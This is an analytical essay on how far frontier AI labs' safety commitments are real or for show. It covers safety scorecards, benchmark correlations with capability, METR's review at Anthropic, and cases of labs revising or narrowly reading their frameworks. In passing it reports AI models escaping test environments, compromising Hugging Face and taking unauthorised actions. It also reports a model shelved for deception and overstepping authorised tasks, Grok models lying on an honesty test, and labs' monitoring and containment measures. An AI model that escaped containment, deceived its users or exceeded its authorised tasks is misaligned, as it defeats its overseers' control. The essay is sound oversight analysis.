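These scores measure whether a lab has made a promise and how detailed it is, not whether the promise is a good one. As Stelling and colleagues point out, a lab could score well on the criterion for danger thresholds by setting them so high that its models never reach one in time. It could also promise an outside audit and then choose an auditor who knows too little to find anything.

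Rankings can change a lot with the choice of evidence. Meta scored 21% for its safety framework and Google DeepMind 20%, because Meta's was more explicit about how a catastrophe might happen and how it would monitor models after release. On AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers a broader range of practices, DeepMind got 20% and Meta 5%. Both rankings could be right about what they measure, but a recruit's choice of employer might depend on which one they consulted.

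Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI, where they worked, had also helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%. This needn't mean that they favoured G42, since a company advised by the people who wrote the criteria should do well on them. Any lab that studies the scoring rules should also do well, whether or not it changes anything else.

### The AI Safety Index

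The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has a wider scope. Its summer edition covers nine companies, with evidence arranged under 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff gathered the evidence until 3 June 2026 from public documents, press reports, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A+ to F in the domains they knew about, weighting the indicators as they chose, and the institute averaged their grades.

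| Company | Overall | Information Sharing | Current Harms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | D | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D | C- |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral | F | D- | F |

The grades mix display with substance. The table below sorts some of the indicators by what earns a company credit.

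| Indicator | What earns credit | Display or substance? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superintelligence statement of October 2025 | Endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe | Display |
| Extreme-risk transparency | Leaders who talk publicly about catastrophe | Display |
| Whistleblowing policy transparency | A policy that outsiders can read | Display |
| EU code of practice | Signing it | Mostly display, though signing brings some duties |
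| Testing by outsiders before release | Giving independent experts meaningful access | Substance, but known mainly from the company's own account |
| Whistleblowing track record | Staff who can raise concerns without retaliation | Substance, when a case becomes public |
| Major safety incidents | Few serious harms, and a good response to them | Substance, when somebody reports the harm |
| Protection against fine-tuning | Safeguards that users can't remove by training the model further | Substance |

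Nearly all of the ten Information Sharing indicators measure what a company shows outsiders, and one of them is whether it answered the institute's own survey. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got their best grades in this domain. They got their worst in Existential Safety, which covers how a company would control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and no company scored above a D+ there. Reviewers may have set a higher standard for Existential Safety, but the pattern is also consistent with transparency being easier than control.

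The index grades whistleblowing policies and whistleblowing records separately, which allows a small direct comparison of displayed and actual practice. Reviewers found that the record didn't match the policy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or Alibaba. Meta's policy was reasonably good on paper, for example, but the company was enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. This comparison works only where a dispute has become public. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had no reported cases, and reviewers disagreed about whether that counted in their favour.

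The survey also revealed facts that the companies' publications had not made clear. Only OpenAI explained how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it indicated that some testing finished after broad internal use had begun. The reviewers criticised this, although the other companies may have done the same or worse without saying so.

One of the institute's main findings is that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI do less on safety than their rhetoric suggests, which makes stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". For example, OpenAI has called for global institutions that could slow AI development but opposed California's SB-53. Reviewers saw a similar gap between the public statements of Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, and Google's political conduct.

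Much of the evidence for this finding is about lobbying. Lobbying is a better guide to a company's priorities than speeches are, because it can change what the company has to do. But it is weak evidence of how thoroughly the company tests its models, and a careful lab might oppose a safety bill that it thought was badly written.

The Future of Life Institute is also an advocate. It organised the superintelligence statement, and companies score higher on one of its indicators if they endorse it. Another indicator covers companies' positions on AI safety laws, and the report ends with a call for labs to keep earlier promises to pause. The reviewers set the grades, but the institute chose the reviewers and the indicators, and some of the reviewers run campaigning organisations.

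An advocate can still grade accurately, but any bias would probably favour labs whose leaders warn of catastrophe and support regulation. Mistral, whose leaders play down such risks, came last. But it also did badly on safety tests that other organisations designed, so its low grade can't be entirely a matter of opinion.

One could estimate r from the index by using Information Sharing as a measure of display and Current Harms as a measure of substance. Converting the letter grades to numbers then gives a correlation of 0.79 across the nine companies. If this estimate were right, it would be good news, because selection made labs safer in the worked example whenever r was above 0.5.

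The correlation of 0.79 is weak evidence that companies that look safe are safe. With only nine companies, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.95. Some reviewers may have graded both domains, so that a good impression of a company raised both grades. The Current Harms grade, used here to measure substance, also depends partly on what companies disclose. If the true correlation between substance and display were only 0.3, but the grade were an even mixture of the two, the grade's correlation with display would be 0.81. A result of 0.79 is therefore about what one would expect even if how safe a company looks were a poor guide to how safe it is.

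The various scores also confirm each other less than they seem to. The index and SaferAI both put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top for safety frameworks, but these results are not fully independent, because SaferAI supplied the index's framework indicators and the evidence behind them.

### Testing the models

A benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions or tasks, avoids some of these problems because outsiders can run it on a model. But a good score may reflect only the model's general ability. Ren and colleagues (2024) tested how often this happens.

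The researchers took the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to reduce each model's results to one capability score. These scores captured about 71% of the variation in the results. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings.

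| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful or power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
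| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, the two main American college entrance tests, have a correlation of 81.5%. TruthfulQA scores were therefore about as strongly correlated with general ability as scores on these two exams are with each other. The negative correlations are more worrying, because they mean more capable models tended to be more sycophantic and to behave worse in the games.

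The formula behind a safety score can matter as much as the topic it covers. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. One common measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy on a test of general knowledge, while another measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5%. A lab could therefore make its model more accurate, without working on calibration, and report the better Brier score as progress on honesty about uncertainty.

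A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions, for example, is better for its users, whatever the reason. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since a test that measured nothing would have one too.

These figures are dated. The models included Llama 3 and Mixtral, which are far behind current systems, and newer training methods may have changed the correlations. Ren and colleagues recommended that anyone publishing a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. Public scores still rely heavily on benchmarks, which make up four of the nine indicators under Current Harms in the 2026 index. One of the four is a suite from the Center for AI Safety, where most of Ren's team worked. It tests calibration, honesty under pressure and resistance to misuse, so it covers more of a model's behavior, not just its knowledge.

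Reviewers for the index were still cautious, and one called passing the benchmarks a matter of "basic functionality". OpenAI's models scored well, but the company faced lawsuits over users' suicides. A benchmark can show how a model answers a fixed set of questions, but not how it will behave over months of conversation with a vulnerable person.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models, has had much closer access than any of these scorers. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

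METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which matters for safety because a lab whose models improve faster has less time to find problems with each one. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

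Even with this access, METR's estimate depended on the method. Its main measure gave 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

METR could also compare a public safety statement with the private evidence for it. Anthropic had said in an August risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster but hadn't yet doubled its speed (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the central estimate in the private version was also just below a factor of two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But in that version Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this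 factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement may have been true, since 1.97 is less than two, but it left out Anthropic's doubt about its own estimate. No score based on public documents could have detected that omission.

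The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety framework includes an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, whose own reading of the assessment was that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November.

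The public still can't check most of this. Under the terms of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR also published a table describing the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

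Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a detailed account of how a lab doubled its speed would help rivals do the same, but outsiders can't tell whether it is the only reason. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it, and METR says much of the redacted evidence could be read in more than one way.

METR has some reasons of its own to be cautious about offending labs. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work. But it depends on labs for access, and they let it use their models for free. METR criticised Anthropic while the company was preparing to go public, which suggests that its dependence on labs hadn't stopped it from criticising them.

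The depth of such reviews varies a lot, even at a single lab. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the report that Anthropic had written for internal use. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing. An earlier, harsher review by METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a survey about model use that provided little evidence of the overall risk.

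Sometimes a lab doesn't know how well its own safety measures are working. A blogger's summary of the August document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. The gap affected the company's assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, so during that time even an honest answer to an outsider's question could have been wrong.

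The public knows about several faults in Anthropic's reporting because Anthropic disclosed one and let METR look for others. A lab that allowed no outside review would have a cleaner public record, which makes it hard to compare labs fairly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a better basis for comparison here, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part. It was a pilot study of the danger from AI agents that these companies used internally, and METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, nobody had removed anything important to its conclusions. But all four companies had agreed to take part, so the study provides no information about labs that would have refused.

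### What would measure substance

To estimate r properly, researchers would need a measure of substance that a lab can't improve by publishing more. One candidate is the number of serious incidents per use. Suppose one lab's models cause 40 incidents in a billion conversations, and another's cause 30 in 200 million. The first lab has more incidents, but its rate is 0.04 per million conversations, compared with 0.15 for the second. Outsiders can count some incidents from lawsuits and press reports, but they usually need the lab's help to learn how many conversations there were.

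A lab that looks harder for incidents will find more of them, so if each lab counts its own, the most careful one may have the worst figures. A fairer comparison would have an outside group judge random samples of conversations from every lab by the same rules, with protections for users' privacy.

Incident rates are useful only for measuring harms that are fairly common. If ten labs each go a year without a catastrophe, the annual risk per lab could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For rare harms, researchers would have to study near misses, such as an AI agent that escapes from a test environment but does no damage.

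Surprise audits could measure whether labs keep their promises. An auditor might pick ten commitments at random from a lab's framework and ask to see the records the same day. If the lab were breaking a fifth of its commitments, the auditor would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one broken commitment, assuming the records weren't falsified. An audit announced months ahead would partly measure how well the lab prepares for audits.

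Security tests could fill the largest gap in the existing scores. The Future of Life Institute says it can't assess what companies spend on protecting model weights because they rarely disclose it, and the White House study had the same problem. A tester could hire professional hackers to try to steal a decoy file stored in the same way as the real weights. Publishing only whether they succeeded and how long they took would help thieves much less than publishing a description of the defences. The results would be comparable between labs if the hackers had the same time and budget at each.

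Even with perfect measurements, there would be too few labs to estimate precisely how closely public scores track actual practice. If researchers measured twelve labs and found a correlation of 0.5 between the two, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.83. Testing the same twelve labs more often would make each lab's score more accurate, but it wouldn't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only twelve labs.

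Following each lab over several years might be more informative. Researchers could see whether its incident rate or its resistance to hackers improved after it published a stronger framework and worsened after it weakened one. They would have to allow for changes in the models' capabilities, because a more capable model may make fewer everyday mistakes anyway.

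## Did labs keep their safety commitments when keeping them became costly?

Following a safety framework requires little of a lab while its models are far below the danger thresholds. By early 2026, the leading labs had models near or past some of those thresholds, and keeping their promises could mean delaying a launch or paying for safeguards that rivals did not use.

Several of the cases below come from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. Gallagher describes them on the group's behalf in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The group campaigns for stricter rules and looks for broken promises, so its cases can't show how often labs keep their commitments.

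When a lab breaks or rewrites a promise, there are at least three ways to read it, and they call for different evidence.

| Reading | Evidence that would support it |
| --- | --- |
| Display without substance | The lab did little to prepare for the rule, even when preparing was cheap |
| Honest revision of a poor rule | Someone had found a specific fault before the rule became costly, and the new rule does the old one's job |
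| Sound rule abandoned under competition | The lab loosened the rule as it was about to bind, for reasons that would disappear if rivals slowed down too |

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which matched levels of AI capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside account of the policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The original wording, which PC Gamer quotes, was a little softer, in that the system "implicitly" required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

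The promise had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards for the first time, including classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to develop these safeguards. In its first yearly review, the company also disclosed some lapses, including finishing one round of tests three days late and running some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities.

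Anthropic has revised the policy eight times. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes these changes.

| Version | Change | Anthropic's reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests at least every six months instead of every three | Teams were testing often instead of testing well |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests before building models at the current level | Dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels |
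| 2.2, May 2025 | Level 3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse by ordinary users was the bigger danger |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No more promise to pause, but regular public risk reports | One lab can't make the industry safe |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Anthropic's trust can demand outside review of a risk report | – |
| 3.4, July 2026 | At least 200 employees see the full risk report, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Some information is too sensitive to share so widely |

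Some revisions strengthened parts of the policy. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 also added danger thresholds, and the April 2026 change gave outsiders more power. But Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard in the month it first had to meet that standard. Its explanation is reasonable but would have been more persuasive if Anthropic had made the change a year earlier.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

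Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) sets out what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and separately lists more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Anthropic gave several reasons when it announced the change. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But a long laboratory trial hadn't shown that the risk was high either, and stronger models appear by the time such a trial ends. Anthropic also said that governments had been slow to act, and that a company might be unable to meet the requirements of the highest levels alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that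 security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

Anthropic had left those higher levels largely undefined, and it could have formally kept its promise by setting easy requirements for them. It said this would undermine the spirit of the policy, and it chose to rewrite the policy openly.

People at the company have been blunter about the pressure. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that they had them could force a ruinous slowdown while competitors kept building. According to Gallagher, he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". A board member preferred flexibility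 to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", Semafor reports, but the promise had been a credible signal because it bound the company.

The ambiguity of the tests is a real fault in the old rule, and Anthropic had noticed it before the rewrite. Two weeks earlier, the company had decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but warned that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. That supports the idea of an honest revision, but it also means Anthropic dropped the promise just as its models seemed to be nearing a threshold. Ambiguity alone doesn't explain the decision, because Anthropic says it had added the safeguards in unclear cases, and it could have kept doing so.

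Anthropic's remaining argument is that if one lab pauses and the others don't, the labs with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful lab loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected competition to make keeping it harmful.

Much therefore depends on whether a pause by one lab would reduce the risk. Suppose that four labs each add 1 percentage point a year to the chance of a catastrophe and a more careful fifth lab adds 0.5, for a total of about 4.5%. If the careful lab stops, the total falls to about 4%, unless its absence makes the others more dangerous. A rise of 0.125 percentage points at each of the four would cancel the benefit. That could happen if they relied on the careful lab's published research. But they might also slow down once they had one less rival. Nobody knows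 which effect is larger, and a company that would lose revenue by pausing has a reason to believe that a pause wouldn't help.

The policy researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that labs would discard their safety policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors and computing suppliers behind expensive training runs wouldn't tolerate the loss. Their prediction came true 19 months later, which is better evidence for the influence of competition than an explanation critics came up with afterwards. Anthropic's reasoning is also consistent with that influence, since a binding rule for every lab would remove most of its objection to pausing.

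The replacement for the old rule has had some success. Anthropic now publishes safety goals that it sets itself, calls non-binding, and grades its own progress on. One was to build an internal method for finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons classifiers that worked at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. This is real safety work, but it doesn't stop training when safeguards aren't ready, which was the old rule's purpose.

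### A second document for California

Anthropic endorsed SB-53, California's law on safety frameworks. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy, the obvious choice. Gallagher describes the new framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them.

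At that point the promise to pause was still in Anthropic's detailed voluntary policy, which California couldn't enforce. The document the state could enforce committed Anthropic to much less.

Anthropic says it wants the Responsible Scaling Policy to focus on the measures it considers most important, and that it deals with legal duties elsewhere. For example, it uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, while laws such as SB-53 define the term with specific thresholds. These are sensible reasons to have two documents, but they don't explain why the legal one contains so little, since Anthropic could have copied the promise to pause into it.

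A cautious lawyer would probably have advised against that. If Anthropic's own staff couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, a regulator might decide that it had and call the release a violation. Any law that punishes labs for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write fewer rules. Still, the law's fines were too small to be much of a deterrent. About two months later, Anthropic changed its mind, but the earlier choice is better evidence that it wanted the freedom to do so than that it never meant to keep its word.

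### Anthropic meets one of its thresholds

The new policy soon faced its own test, over its early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A lab meets this threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress in AI abilities doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

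Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding standard. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better algorithms together produce a ninefold gain in a normal year. Doubling that rate would fit two such years of progress into one, an 81-fold gain.

Anthropic changed this definition twice in 2026, each time making the threshold harder to meet. In April it specified that it meant twice the progress, not twice the researcher productivity, because doubling productivity might not double progress. In July it added that steady or slowing progress wouldn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It explained that the threshold was meant to detect the start of a runaway acceleration, which had proved difficult to define. Both changes appear in the public changelog. Anthropic might have made them to avoid meeting the threshold or to clarify a vague idea.

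The adjustments didn't keep Anthropic below the threshold for long. On 10 November the company declared that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the declaration in an amendment to Anthropic's prospectus but no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. A lab that only wanted to look candid would have put it somewhere more prominent. Outsiders still can't assess the forecasts behind the declaration, because the filing doesn't specify the future models or the expected acceleration.

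METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by mid-July, in which case the company could perhaps have spoken up sooner. But Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

The declaration is some evidence for Karnofsky's argument. Meeting the threshold no longer obliged Anthropic to stop, so it had less reason to deny having met it. Its new obligations are comparatively mild. It plans to record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or models, to carry out ambitious security projects, and to assess its models' alignment systematically. If it removes important information from a risk report on a model that meets the threshold, it must let an outside reviewer see the full version.

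Anthropic has kept a narrower promise to delay. It applies if Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a model past this threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It also applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has it safely contained and Anthropic can't yet match them. In both cases Anthropic would need to know a lot about its rivals' private work, and it admits that it often won't. Amodei wrote in November that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, Anthropic will seldom have a large enough lead to trigger the promise.

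As of 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed the July version as current.

### Rules that labs read narrowly

Other labs left their rules alone but interpreted them in ways that let a model go ahead.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to the model's safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

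OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't. Two outside critics, Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was clear, but nobody had the authority to settle the question before the release.

OpenAI's reading also has a practical problem. It makes the safeguards depend on long-range autonomy, which the company said it had no robust way to evaluate, so they may not be triggered when they are needed. Dated drafts of the framework could show whether OpenAI intended the narrower meaning from the beginning. If it did, the rule was badly written and needed correcting. If the narrow reading first appeared when the model was ready to ship, competition or convenience would be a better explanation. The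 admission on page 29 is evidence against a deliberate cover-up, although anyone who read only the introduction would have got the wrong impression.

Whether Google kept its commitment depends on what counts as a new model. In its framework, Google promises to run evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

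When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. After a further question, the spokesperson added that Google had run some new safety tests and that the results supported the launch. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out seven days later, and Google published a separate model card for it. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

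The gap lasted only seven days, and Google may well have run the tests before the launch and published the results late. If so, it kept its promise to evaluate the model but was late in showing that it had, which would be the reverse of safety-washing. But the spokesperson's first answer would then have been misleading, since it pointed to the evaluations of an older model. The date on Google's internal test report would largely settle whether the tests came before the launch.

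xAI made a promise that was unusually easy to check. In August 2025, six months after its own deadline, it published a full safety framework. In it, xAI committed not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise says it believes. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on that test.

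xAI explained that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that dishonesty may matter more in a coding agent, which can take actions on its own. A more basic difficulty for xAI is that it could have written an exemption for coding models into a policy that was only a week old. It is hard to see this as an honest revision, because xAI had no new experience to learn from and didn't revise anything. Competition may have played a part, but a lab that sets aside a rule in its first week probably never organised its releases around it. Of all these cases, this one fits display without substance best.

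The later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but only a lying rate of 49% would be just under the limit. The rule may have begun to work and xAI may have trained the model to lie less, or xAI may have trained it to do well on MASK. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance could move the score by about three percentage points in either direction, so the result doesn't show that the model was below the limit. An honesty test that xAI hadn't seen would help to distinguish real improvement from practice on MASK.

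### Delays that no rule required

According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index concluded that by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their formal promises to pause, and described this as "moving the goalposts". Yet in the following months two of those companies held back work on safety grounds several times.

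The first delays followed accidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to other systems after the company accidentally gave them internet access during a test, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own tests and some training.

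Both companies also spent money on prevention. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and pauses the model if they can't resolve the problem by then. Anthropic built a tool to block attempted escapes and, starting in April, moved about 150 engineers to security from product work, which had a cost because they would otherwise have been building things to sell. But a company whose AI has just broken into somebody else's computers would want better controls even if it cared only about avoiding lawsuits.

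OpenAI then cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

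Outsiders rarely hear about blocked releases like this one, which is strong evidence that OpenAI's safety work is not all display. A lab that wanted only to look safe could have released the model with a reassuring system card. However, deception and overstepping also make an AI agent a worse product, so a lab with no interest in preventing catastrophe might have made the same choice. OpenAI also lost little by blocking the release, since the replacement arrived within weeks of the planned date. A model that was reliable for customers but dangerous in the hands of a terrorist would be a harder test of OpenAI's priorities.

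Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was closer to that harder test, because the danger came from what the model could do for attackers. Anthropic released a version of Mythos to the public on 9 June, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), so the company lost about two months of general sales.

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei said the company had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve alignment and protect the model's weights from theft. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if it needed to (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that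 he also wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. It was moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work.

If the leading labs are about three months apart, a six-week delay is nearly half of a typical lead. Yet Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened. Investors may have liked the caution or taken it as a sign that the next model would be very powerful. They may also have been reacting to weekend rumours, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed, that it had found a way to defeat encryption. Amodei couldn't have been sure of the reaction in advance, so the rise doesn't make the decision insincere. But the delay reveals little about what Anthropic would do if its share price fell.

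The timing also gives some reason to doubt the motive. More than 100 people had protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its listing, and a few days earlier a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had said that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Some of Anthropic's critics were people it might want to hire.

Amodei's proposals suggest that competition still limits what Anthropic will do alone. He wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build its successor, but Anthropic itself will try only 14. The trial suggests that Anthropic sees some value in waiting, and it could presumably wait the full 60 days if it didn't fear its rivals.

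These delays support Anthropic's claim that it can drop a promise to pause and still pause. They are a poor substitute for the promise in one respect, because a voluntary delay depends on whoever is in charge at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes a very broad commitment of this kind, saying that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Only a change of mind by the company would trigger it, not a test result. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If so, outsiders have little idea what evidence would change Amodei's mind.

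### Staff who doubt that their models are safe to release

The labs' next safety decisions may require them to give up more. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and in internal tests these have been hard to contain or control. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop.

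"Many" could mean a few dozen people or most of the research staff, and worried employees are probably more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But these employees know the labs from inside and have a financial interest in releasing the models, so their doubts carry more weight than an outside critic's. Their doubts are also evidence that at least some staff take safety seriously, and so evidence against the view that safety at these labs is only for show.

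OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back. Employees are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. The labs would give up some revenue but could still use the models to speed up their own research, so they would lose much less than if they stopped development. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

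It would also leave the public with less information. Anthropic has made one relevant promise, which is to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose much greater risks of misalignment or runaway research than any it has publicly analysed. The policy sets no deadline for making that determination.

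## Do rival labs copy safety practices or only their published form?

Anthropic has long argued that a careful lab at the front of the industry makes its rivals more careful. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this the "Race to the Top". If he is right, the earlier examples, in which careful labs lose ground to careless ones, leave out an important effect.

In his November essay, Amodei describes the strategy as setting a good example and relying on "market-like forces" to make other companies follow it. His main example is recruitment. Many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, X, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in X. He acknowledges that a leading lab has more power to raise its rivals' standards but also speeds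 up the whole field.

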